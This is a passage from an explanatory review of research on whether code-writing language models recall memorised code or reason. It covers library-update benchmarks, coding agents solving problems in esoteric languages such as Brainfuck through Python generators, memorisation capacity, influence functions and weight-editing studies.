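Misra and colleagues also let models see the result of a simple test and revise their code. On the separate hidden tests, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 44% to 68%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 49% to 66%. A model that could only repeat its strongest memory would have written the same call again, so these models gave up remembered answers when the test result contradicted them.

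Some of the improvement may have required little reasoning, because an error message can contain the answer. In the violin plot problem, the message gives `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` as the replacements for `bw`. Self-correction shows that evidence can override what a model remembers, but the models had probably seen several versions of each library in training, so an error may have prompted them to recall a different version.

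Documentation helped less than error messages. With a tool for searching the documentation, GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 58.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 59.4%, the best result with documentation. The comparison with error messages isn't quite fair, because the tool found only about half of the relevant material, so many of the remaining failures may not have come from models ignoring documentation.

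The results for agents also suggest that running code helps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working as an agent with web search, solved 41.7% of the problems when it couldn't run its code and 55.3% when it could. But an agent framework didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.8% both on its own and in Claude Code. All of these agents used models from 2025 or earlier.

An agent gets no error to learn from when outdated code still runs. For example, `np.trapz` still runs in NumPy 2.0, so an agent that uses it may never find out that the name has changed. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, but the model never used it, even with the library version in every prompt and time to reason.

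Telling an agent about a change works better than leaving the agent to notice it. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) gave coding agents old or updated written instructions for 80 tasks, where the update added a rule about a particular command, option or file. With the updated instructions, the agents took the required action 23 percentage points more often on average. The update helped Qwen3.5-27B even when the agent with the old instructions had already seen the right name in its own command output.

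## Whether agents can program in languages they have hardly seen

The libraries in the tests described so far were new to the models, but the code around them was ordinary Python, Java or JavaScript. In an unfamiliar programming language, a model has to write even a loop or an addition by new rules. The research group Lossfunk published two studies of such languages in 2026, both using the same 80 problems. Models solved very few of the problems in the March study, but one coding agent solved nearly all of them in the June study.

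### Easy problems in strange languages

Sharma and Chopra built EsoLang-Bench, the March benchmark, around five esoteric languages, which programmers invent as puzzles or jokes and hardly ever use for practical work. In a revised version of the paper, they counted the GitHub repositories labelled with each language and found that Python had 340 to over 60,000 times as many, depending on the language.

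| Language | How a program works | Best model, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | execution moves around a grid of characters in four directions | 11.2 |
| Brainfuck | eight symbols move along a row of memory cells and change their values | 6.2 |
| Shakespeare | the program is a play, and the dialogue sets and prints values | 2.5 |
| Unlambda | functions apply to other functions, with no variables | 1.2 |
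| Whitespace | every command consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks | 0 |

The problems range from adding two numbers to counting primes and finding the survivor of an elimination game. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and the two other models compared missed one each. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem outside the 20 easiest.

Each prompt described the language, including all its instructions, and gave a few worked examples, so in principle the models had the facts they needed. Adding three solved problems raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.505). The best results came from running a model's program and returning the errors, along with the expected output of every test, for up to five rounds of corrections.

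These results seem to strongly support the recall view, because the documentation should have closed most of the gap with Python if models only lacked information. Sharma and Chopra similarly take them as a sign that models can't transfer their reasoning to languages they have barely seen. However, a problem that is easy in Python can be much harder in one of these languages.

### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

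Brainfuck has a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer to the current cell. The symbols `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the cell by one, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. The code between `[` and `]` repeats until the current cell is zero. This program reads two characters, adds them and prints the result:

```brainfuck
,>,[-<+>]<.
```

The loop subtracts one from the second cell and adds one to the first until the second is zero. Given the input `23`, the program prints `e`, because the characters "2" and "3" are stored as the numbers 50 and 51, and their sum, 101, is the code for "e". Subtracting 48 before printing gives the right answer, 5, but this only works for single digits with a sum below ten.

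One of the benchmark's easy problems is to add two integers, which takes one short line in Python. Its tests include 999 + 1 and −50 + −25, and neither 999 nor −50 fits in a cell. A correct program therefore has to keep each digit in its own cell, carry from one to the next, record the signs and drop leading zeros from the answer.

### Syntax errors and wrong answers

Sharma and Chopra also sorted the failures by type. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the interpreter rejected only 15 to 20% of the programs before running them, and 35 to 60% ran but gave a wrong answer. In Whitespace and Unlambda, it rejected 90 to 100%. They conclude that models learn a language's syntax from a moderate amount of public code but still can't reason in it, and that with less code they don't learn the syntax either.

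But the languages also differ in how easy it is to write an invalid program. A Brainfuck interpreter ignores any character that isn't a command and rejects a program only if its brackets don't match. A model could write nonsense in Brainfuck and rarely get a syntax error, so the low error rate is weak evidence of what it had learned.

The score of zero in Whitespace is doubtful for other reasons. According to the revised paper, the three solved examples in the prompt were benchmark problems. Unless the scoring excluded them, a model could have scored 3.8% by copying them, but every model scored 0%. A model that can't copy a program from its prompt has trouble producing the text, regardless of how well it reasons.

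The original paper suggested that models might handle runs of spaces badly because of how they split text into tokens. Sharma and Chopra later checked this and found that the models' tokenisers could reproduce a correct Whitespace program exactly. They report that models kept adding visible text, such as an introduction in English, even when told not to, and that the interpreter rejected it. Yet they also describe Whitespace as a language that ignores visible characters. If the interpreter was stricter than the language, it may have caused some of the failures, although the spaces in an English sentence would have spoilt most programs anyway.

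### The same problems with an interpreter and a workspace

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the problems to six coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems of a language in one session, with a reference card for the language, and could keep files from one problem to the next. It could run its programs without limit on inputs it made up. It then had three chances to pass six hidden tests, without seeing their inputs or expected outputs.

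| Agent | Whitespace, % solved | Shakespeare, % solved | Befunge-98, % solved | Brainfuck, % solved | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

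These differences are large for agents that scored within seven points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug reports from popular Python projects. They also aren't due to luck, since Sharma and colleagues ran three sessions for each agent and language, and the number of problems solved never varied by more than two between sessions.

GPT-5.4's reported score on Brainfuck rose from 6.2% with five rounds of feedback to 98.8% as an agent. However, the original version of the EsoLang-Bench paper gives exactly the same low scores for an older model, GPT-5.2, so it's unclear which model produced them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a newer model. The figures for Kimi K2.5 have a similar problem, since the study's settings list it under the name of an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

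Access to an interpreter wasn't enough by itself. In March, Sharma and Chopra also tested two agents that could run their own code. OpenAI's Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, and Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, solved 12.5%. Opus 4.6, the next version, solved 80% in June. The later agents may have had more chances to test and revise their code, and their reference card included advice such as keeping a written map of what each memory cell holds.

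The June documentation may have been better in other ways too. The March paper prints a Shakespeare program containing the line "You are 72." as a verified solution, but the June reference card gives that line as an example of invalid code.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 mostly stopped writing Brainfuck by hand. They wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. Nothing in the prompt suggested this. Here is a simplified version of the kind of generator that both agents built:

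```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.ptr = "", 0

    def goto(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.ptr
        self.code += ">" * step + "<" * -step
        self.ptr = cell

    def add(self, src, dst):    # adds src to dst and empties src
        self.goto(src)
        self.code += "[-"
        self.goto(dst)
        self.code += "+"
        self.goto(src)
        self.code += "]"
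```

In Python, repeating a string a negative number of times gives an empty string, so each call to `goto` writes only one kind of arrow. At the start of a program, `add(1, 0)` produces `>[-<+>]`, the same loop as in the earlier example. If the next call is `add(7, 2)`, the pointer is already at cell 1, so the generator writes `>>>>>>[-<<<<<+>>>>>]`. Someone writing this by hand has to count the arrows every time, and one missing arrow breaks the code after it.

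Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, none of them longer than 115 characters. Its fourth program, which had to add two integers, was 1,884 characters written by hand, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python library for generating Brainfuck, and the next program, at 24,500 characters, passed all six tests. It kept using the library for later problems.

In another recorded session, the agent's first generator for this problem passed two of the six tests. Opus identified overflow and negative numbers as the causes of the failures, and rewrote the generator to store decimal digits and a sign. Later it needed the lowest common multiple of two numbers. It already had code for their greatest common divisor, so it decided to divide one number by that divisor before multiplying by the other, to keep the intermediate values small.

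Opus also changed standard algorithms to suit the language. The usual way to check whether one string is a rotation of another is to join the second to itself and search for the first in the result. Opus rejected this because searching for text is hard in Brainfuck, and planned to try each possible rotation in turn. This is reasoning in the sense used here, because the agent worked out which algorithm would be easiest to build from the operations it had.

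Every model had scored zero in Whitespace in March, but it became the easiest of the four languages. Before starting the first problem, Opus wrote an 84-line program that translated readable commands such as "push" and "add" into spaces and tabs. The March models may have understood the language better than their scores suggest and failed mainly at writing invisible characters.

### Taking generators away and giving them to weaker agents

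To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The agents also lost the command line, which they could otherwise have used to run batches of tests, so the missing generators may not explain the whole drop.

Still, 27 and 29 are far more than the five Brainfuck problems that the best model solved with feedback in March. Only 20 of the 80 problems are in the easy group, so Opus must have solved at least seven harder ones by hand, and GPT-5.4 at least nine. In March, no model had solved any of the harder problems. Strong agents could therefore write some fairly complicated Brainfuck without Python.

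The choice of Python mattered little. When Sharma and colleagues told the agents to write their generators in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust generators, Opus solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

The other agents could have written generators too, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether they just hadn't thought of it. They gave three weaker agents detailed written advice based on Opus's work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler (a program that translates code into another language), store numbers as separate digits, and fix the generator instead of patching its output. In a further test, they gave the agents both the advice and a small library of working code that contained no solutions to benchmark problems.

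| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With advice | With advice and library | Befunge-98: alone | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

(Problems solved out of 80.)

Advice alone made little difference, so lacking the idea wasn't why the weaker agents failed. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus had on its own. Sonnet could evidently combine the library's parts into programs but hadn't managed to build reliable parts itself. Haiku 4.5 couldn't make use of the library.

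This explanation fits Brainfuck better than Befunge-98. The Brainfuck library handled arithmetic, printing and cell allocation, while the Befunge-98 library consisted of a simulator for running programs, although the agents already had an interpreter. It's therefore hard to say why GPT-5.4 mini went from 11 problems to 64. Perhaps a simulator written in Python is easier to build into the agent's own test scripts.

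Sharma and colleagues let the agents test their code with 3, 5, 15, 30 or unlimited interpreter runs per problem. As the limit rose, Opus improved on both languages, Sonnet improved only on Befunge-98, and Haiku, the weakest agent, improved on neither. Opus, the strongest, solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet, because code from earlier problems reduced the tokens needed for later ones.

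### Whether the agents only fell back on Python

A sceptic can argue that the agents never learned to program in Brainfuck. They turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one by writing Python, and did much worse when they couldn't do this. The results with JavaScript and Rust fit this argument, since those languages are popular too. The idea of a generator may also come from the training data, because programmers have long written compilers that produce Brainfuck. The generators from Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had much the same structure, perhaps because they had a common source or just because the design is sensible.

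However, knowing Python isn't enough to write a correct Brainfuck program. To write `add`, an agent has to know that the loop ends when the current cell reaches zero, that the pointer must be back at the source cell by then, and that the addition empties that cell. To handle 999 + 1, it has to notice that cells can't hold more than 255 and work around that limit. If the agent has misunderstood a rule, the generator will repeat the error in every program it produces. Using a generator therefore doesn't show that an agent doesn't understand Brainfuck, just as people who write compilers can understand machine code without writing it by hand.

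The weaker agents' results are also evidence against the sceptical reading that the strong agents succeeded just by falling back on Python. Kimi K2.5 solved 98.8% of these problems in Python when Sharma and Chopra tested it, so it knew both Python and the algorithms, yet it averaged 11.3% in the unfamiliar languages. The strong agents must have had something else, most likely the ability to work out how a new language behaves and build tools that follow its rules.

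All six agents had the same reference cards and could run as many tests as they liked, so missing information can't explain why the weak ones failed. The results best fit the mixed view, which predicted that strong agents would solve many tasks in a nearly unknown language and weak ones would fail. GPT-5.4's success rate was as close to the level in Python as the missing-information view would predict. The same may be true with a private library, which is usually much less unfamiliar than Brainfuck, as long as the agent can run its code.

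### Rare languages or difficult ones

Most people would also do badly if asked to write a program in Brainfuck after reading a page about it. That wouldn't show that they can't reason, so it's unclear why a model's failure should. Sharma and Chopra report no scores for human programmers and make no claim about how a typical one would do. One author wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation and an interpreter. This shows that the tasks are feasible, but the author could presumably test as often as necessary, while the models had at most five rounds of corrections. The agents in the June study worked under conditions more like the author's.

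Sharma and Chopra argue that the models failed because the languages are rare, not because the problems are difficult. AI systems have reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found a faster way to multiply certain matrices, so difficulty alone doesn't explain their single-digit scores. Models also do nearly as well in Rust as in Python, although there is less Rust to learn from. A model's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an even better example of success at something difficult.

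But a long Brainfuck program is difficult in a different way from a proof, which needs good ideas. The program needs thousands of symbols in exactly the right order, with no names to help the writer keep track. The agents' results suggest that this kind of difficulty matters a great deal. Using Python to generate the Brainfuck more than doubled the number of problems that Opus and GPT-5.4 solved, even though it gave them no more examples of the language.

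Scores didn't follow rarity within the group of languages either. For every 100,000 Python files in a large collection of public code, Sharma and colleagues found about one Brainfuck file. Whitespace files were about ten times rarer than Brainfuck files, and Shakespeare files about a hundred times rarer. Yet all six agents did best or equal best in Whitespace, and five of the six did better in Shakespeare than in Brainfuck. Rarity could still explain part of the gap between these languages and Python, but the differences among them must come mostly from something else.

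The output limit may have lowered the March scores. In the revised EsoLang-Bench paper, a model could produce at most 32,000 tokens per answer. Opus's generated program for adding two integers has 24,500 characters, and one for a later easy problem has 32,522. These programs could take fewer tokens than characters, because several identical symbols in a row often share a token, and a handwritten program could be shorter. But a model may also have needed many of its tokens for reasoning. The June agents had the same limit per turn, but it mattered less because the Python script generated the long program for them.

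Contamination is unlikely to explain the high scores of the two strongest agents, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Both models were out by early March 2026, and Sharma and Chopra published all 80 problems with their test cases, including the "hidden" ones, around the beginning of May, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. An agent with internet access could have looked them up, although the rules forbade web searches. A high score on these problems will mean less for models trained after the problems were published.

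### An invented language

Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that their results can't prove rarity is the cause, because they can't see what the models trained on, and the languages differ from Python in difficulty as well as rarity. They say a controlled experiment would need a small invented language with syntax as complex as the comparison language's, and models trained on different amounts of it.

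For example, researchers could train three copies of the same model, one on no programs in the new language, one on a hundred and one on a million. All three would then attempt the same problems with the same documentation. If scores rose to match those for Python with more examples, rarity would be the main cause of the poor results. If they stayed low even after a million examples, the language would be difficult in itself. Sharma and colleagues also suggest varying program length and access to tools separately, which would show how much of Brainfuck's difficulty comes from the length of its programs.

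CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) tests models on a private esoteric language, which they have to learn by exploring it, and awards more points for earlier solutions. Nine of the first 16 models solved only one problem in six. Because the language is private, models can't recall earlier programs in it, but they all start with no exposure, so the test can't show how much exposure would have helped. The models also date from 2025, before the agents that did so well in Brainfuck.

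Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems, and possibly another language, to EsoLang-Bench on 1 November 2026. No results from the update appear to be public as of early December. New problems would show whether agents have memorised the old ones, but they may reveal little about differences between the best agents unless they are also harder, since GPT-5.4 failed only one of its 320 attempts on the current set.

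## What training data and model weights show about recall and reasoning

Test scores are based only on what a model writes. Researchers who have a model's weights and training data can also estimate how much it can store, trace which documents influenced an answer, and see which abilities get worse when they remove part of the weights.

### How much a model has room to store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small models can store by training them on random tokens. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it.

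Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, identifying that token takes only one more bit, so the model must have stored the other ten. For $N$ sequences of $S$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, the total is

$$\text{memorised bits}=N S\log_2 V-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(-\log_2 p(x_i)\big)$$

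where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to sequence $i$. As the datasets grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 10 million weights could therefore memorise about 51,000 of these sequences. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

A model with 70 billion weights could store 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A 70-billion-weight model trained on that much data would have one bit of storage for every 60 tokens. Real text is much more predictable than random tokens, but if each token still needed one bit beyond what the model can predict, the model would be full after 1.7% of its training data, so it can't have stored everything verbatim.

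The figure of 3.6 bits per weight depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with another family of small models and found about 0.8. Both experiments measure what training achieved, so the true limit could be higher. But even ten times the capacity would hold only about a sixth of the 15 trillion tokens.

Models have plenty of room for templates, however. Suppose a typical React component has 200 tokens and each token takes 17 bits to store, as much as a random choice from a vocabulary of 130,000. A million such components would take 3.4 billion bits, just over 1% of the capacity. The recall view requires only that models store common solutions, and these would fit within the capacity limit.

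A likely reason models don't know rare libraries is that the training data repeats them too little. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on 8 million random sequences, it stored only a little over half as much as it did with smaller datasets, even though it saw each sequence about 250 times. A rare function may appear in just a handful of files. Lack of space can't explain the problem either, because at 100 bits per function, 100,000 libraries with 500 functions each would take up 2% of the capacity.

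When trained on ordinary web text, the models memorised passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less as they became better at predicting new text. One theory is that a model that can't store every passage has to store what the passages have in common. With enough training text, the models completed passages from that text no more often than passages they had never seen. But Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates from the text, whereas public code contains many near-copies of the same few React components. A model that stores what files have in common could well store those components.

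### Tracing an answer back to documents

Retraining a large model without a document, as counterfactual memorisation requires, is too expensive. Influence functions use only the finished model to estimate how leaving out a document would change an answer:

1. Calculate which small changes to the weights would make the answer more likely.
2. Calculate which small changes to the weights would make a particular training document more likely.
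3. Compare the two sets of changes, adjusting for how strongly the model's overall error reacts to each change. If they point the same way, the document probably made the answer more likely.

In symbols, the influence of document $x$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(x)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x)$$

where $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, $L(x)$ is the model's error on the document, and $H$ describes how the overall error curves as the weights change.

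Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving simple equations.

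For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, while the influential documents were mostly different for each factual question.

Many of the influential documents for the slope questions explained the method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or a formula for calculating a slope. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line. Posts from Stack Exchange, the question-and-answer network that includes Stack Overflow, appeared among the top documents for reasoning ten times as often as chance would predict. Other code appeared twice as often as chance would predict. Code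 was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so it did not always help.

This suggests that the models had learned procedures and applied them to new numbers, as the mixed view predicts. However, the zero for the larger model is weak evidence, because an answer can't rank highly if it isn't among the 5 million documents, and a search of part of the collection found answers to only three steps of the slope and equation problems. The sums are better evidence, because the search found documents containing answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20, and those documents ranked low.

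### Testing the tracing method

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right documents. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. When only the model trained with those sentences learned the construction or fact, they checked whether influence functions could identify those sentences.

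For one construction, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences were of the right kind, but for another, at most 30% were. For facts, the highest share was 35% with one set of training data and 26% with another. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only half of it, such as Paris without France.

Ruis and colleagues may therefore have underestimated how often a factual answer came from a document that stated it. It is also less conclusive than it seemed that documents with answers to sums ranked low, since the method can miss documents that mattered. But Sindlinger and colleagues tested neither arithmetic nor code, and their largest models were the size of GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019. Ruis and colleagues had also checked the method on the 7-billion-weight model. When they removed the documents ranked most influential from a fine-tuning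 set and trained again, accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

### Procedures that carry over to code

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions on programming problems, though only for the examples in a model's later training. Python examples had the most influence on Python answers, but maths problems also helped, especially hard ones. The benefit from maths is hard to explain if the model only recalls stored code templates.

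Kou and colleagues then changed the mix of training examples to include harder maths and easier code. One model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 400 programming problems, rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The gain is about six problems, which could be luck.

Models can also learn a procedure from a description of it. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) found that models could learn to carry out an algorithm from Python source code in their training data, but they carried it out less reliably than when the prompt contained the instructions. Documentation for a private library may therefore be more useful in the prompt than in the training data.

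Models also do better when they are given procedures at the time of use. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) gave models access to 32 million short procedures taken from worked solutions. Scores on six maths, science and coding benchmarks were on average 19.5% higher than without retrieval, and the procedures helped more than retrieved documents did. So besides any shortage of facts, models seem to lack some useful procedures or fail to apply ones they have learned.

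### Removing the parts used for recitation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised text from a model without damaging its other abilities. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change in a particular direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for directions that many of the texts depend on and low for a direction that only one memorised passage depends on, because changing that direction ruins the passage but hardly affects anything else.

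They split each weight matrix into simple components $u_i v_j^{\top}$, each with a coefficient $C_{ij}$, and estimated the curvature of each. They then kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the others:

$$W_{\text{edited}}=\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{kept}} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

Editing three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, stopped most recitation. The model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. Its other abilities suffered much less.

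| Ability | Share of original score kept, % |
|---|---|
| Reciting training passages and famous quotations | 3–16 |
| Arithmetic and other maths | 66–74 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Answering factual questions from a text in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |

Answering a factual question from memory is like remembering an API, and answering it from a supplied text is like reading the API's documentation. The edit impaired the model's ability to recall facts more than its ability to read them from text, so the two abilities seem to depend on partly different weights. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but changed by only a few points on countries' largest cities. Recall of rare APIs may likewise be easier to disrupt than recall of common ones.

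The losses in maths are harder to interpret. In one problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had either memorised sums or used a precise method that depends on rarely used weights. The results fit both explanations, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorised the answers.

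A test on image recognition gives clearer evidence that the method removes memories. Merullo and colleagues trained a model on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that it could learn only by memorising. After the edit, the model gave the memorised label for 3.5% of these photographs, down from 82%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. It could evidently recognise most of them, but had been giving the wrong labels from memory. Something similar may happen when a code model writes a familiar NumPy call despite documentation that specifies a different one.

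Merullo and colleagues didn't test whether the edited language model could write programs. Their closest test was a set of multiple-choice computer science questions, on which the model's score barely changed (26.1% before the edit and 26.3% after).

### Where a model stores API names

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, looked for API knowledge in three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. They wanted to replace outdated names, such as PyTorch's `torch.svd`, with current ones, such as `torch.linalg.svd`. For each API, they measured how strongly small changes to each layer would affect the probability of the new name. Some layers mattered for every API, and others mainly for one.

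Lin and colleagues then retrained only the layers specific to the API, which made the models use the new name in 98 to 99% of the prompts used in training. The models' general programming skill hardly changed. Qwen2.5-Coder's score on HumanEval, for example, went from 46.9% to 46.3%, a difference of one problem. When they retrained every layer instead, the score fell to 36.6%.

A model can therefore learn a new API name with almost no effect on its general programming skill, as the missing-information view would predict. But it can learn the name without learning how to use the function. On real code that differed from the training prompts, the edited models chose the right name 74 to 84% of the time, but their whole call matched the programmer's only 10 to 21% of the time. An exact match is a strict test, since a call with different arguments can also work.

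The layers that Lin and colleagues edited may not store the names. *Darkness Visible* (2026) re-examined "knowledge neurons", small parts of a model that earlier researchers thought stored individual facts. It found many of the same neurons for nearly every prompt, whatever the fact. Switching off the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper compares such neurons to a road sign, which directs drivers but doesn't contain the destination. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) had already found that neurons linked to grammar were concentrated in the same layers as those linked to facts. Lin and colleagues also measured influence on the output, so they may have found where a name is easiest to change.

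A model's preference for a library may be partly separate from its knowledge of that library. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, compared the internal activity of three open models on prompts for two competing libraries. They then added the average difference to the models' activity on other prompts. This often made the models switch libraries, sometimes even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other library. It worked better for common libraries such as NumPy than for rarer ones such as CuPy. They checked which library the models used, but not whether the code worked.

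### Separating what a program does from its language

In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) studied newer and larger models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. They let each model read a description of a program, then blocked its access to the description before it wrote any code. The best models could still write a correct program from the internal state that remained.

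Christensen and colleagues then edited this state. They took the difference between the states for two tasks, such as adding a number's digits and multiplying them, and averaged it over several programming languages. When they added this average to the state for a prompt in another language, the models could write the program for the second task in that language, even though the average included no examples from it. The models therefore seem to represent what a program does separately from the language it is written in, which a store of finished programs would not do.

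The models also copied example programs when they could see them. Gemma 4 31B reproduced an example in the right language word for word in 39 of 40 attempts. When access to the example was blocked, it never reproduced it exactly, but 31 of its 40 programs were correct. With the same block, Qwen3.6 27B went from 40 exact copies to none, and 18 of its programs were correct. Copying a visible example therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to write the program another way. A third model, RWKV-7, is recurrent and produced 35 exact copies from its internal state alone.

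These experiments used only a few short tasks, which Christensen and colleagues chose because the models could solve them without seeing the description. The separation also wasn't perfect. An edit based on Haskell, a language with a very different style, led Gemma to write Haskell-like Java.

### From small open models to frontier models

None of these studies measures how much a frontier code model recalls. The capacity argument applies best to frontier models because its margin is so wide, although Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most 20 million weights. The percentages from the other studies are specific to the models and tasks tested, and aren't estimates for Claude or GPT.

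Some of the patterns seem to hold or strengthen as models grow. In Ruis and colleagues' study, the larger model relied even less on individual documents when reasoning than the smaller one did. Christensen and colleagues found that the best coding models retained the most useful information after losing access to the description. But larger models can also memorise more code, so better reasoning need not mean less recall, as the copying in *E2E-SWE* suggests.

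Ruis and colleagues left later training out of their analysis, which is a bigger obstacle to applying these results because that is when code models are trained on tasks with tests. Even a developer with the weights and all the training data would need a great deal of computing for a full analysis, because ranking all the training documents for a single question takes about as much as the first stage of training.

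Research on how models handle libraries is also at an early stage. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) reports a preliminary result on how models choose the short names that programs give to libraries. The result comes from two models, with 1.3 and 1.5 billion weights, and work on models with about 7 billion is planned.

Researchers could test this more directly with an open code model. They could apply the edit by Merullo and colleagues, then measure how far the model's scores fall on NumPy tasks without documentation and on the same tasks with documentation in ZWC, the renamed version of NumPy. If the model stores API names separately from its ability to program, its NumPy score should fall much further than its ZWC score. If both scores fell equally, its programming skill would depend on the same weights as its memory of the library.
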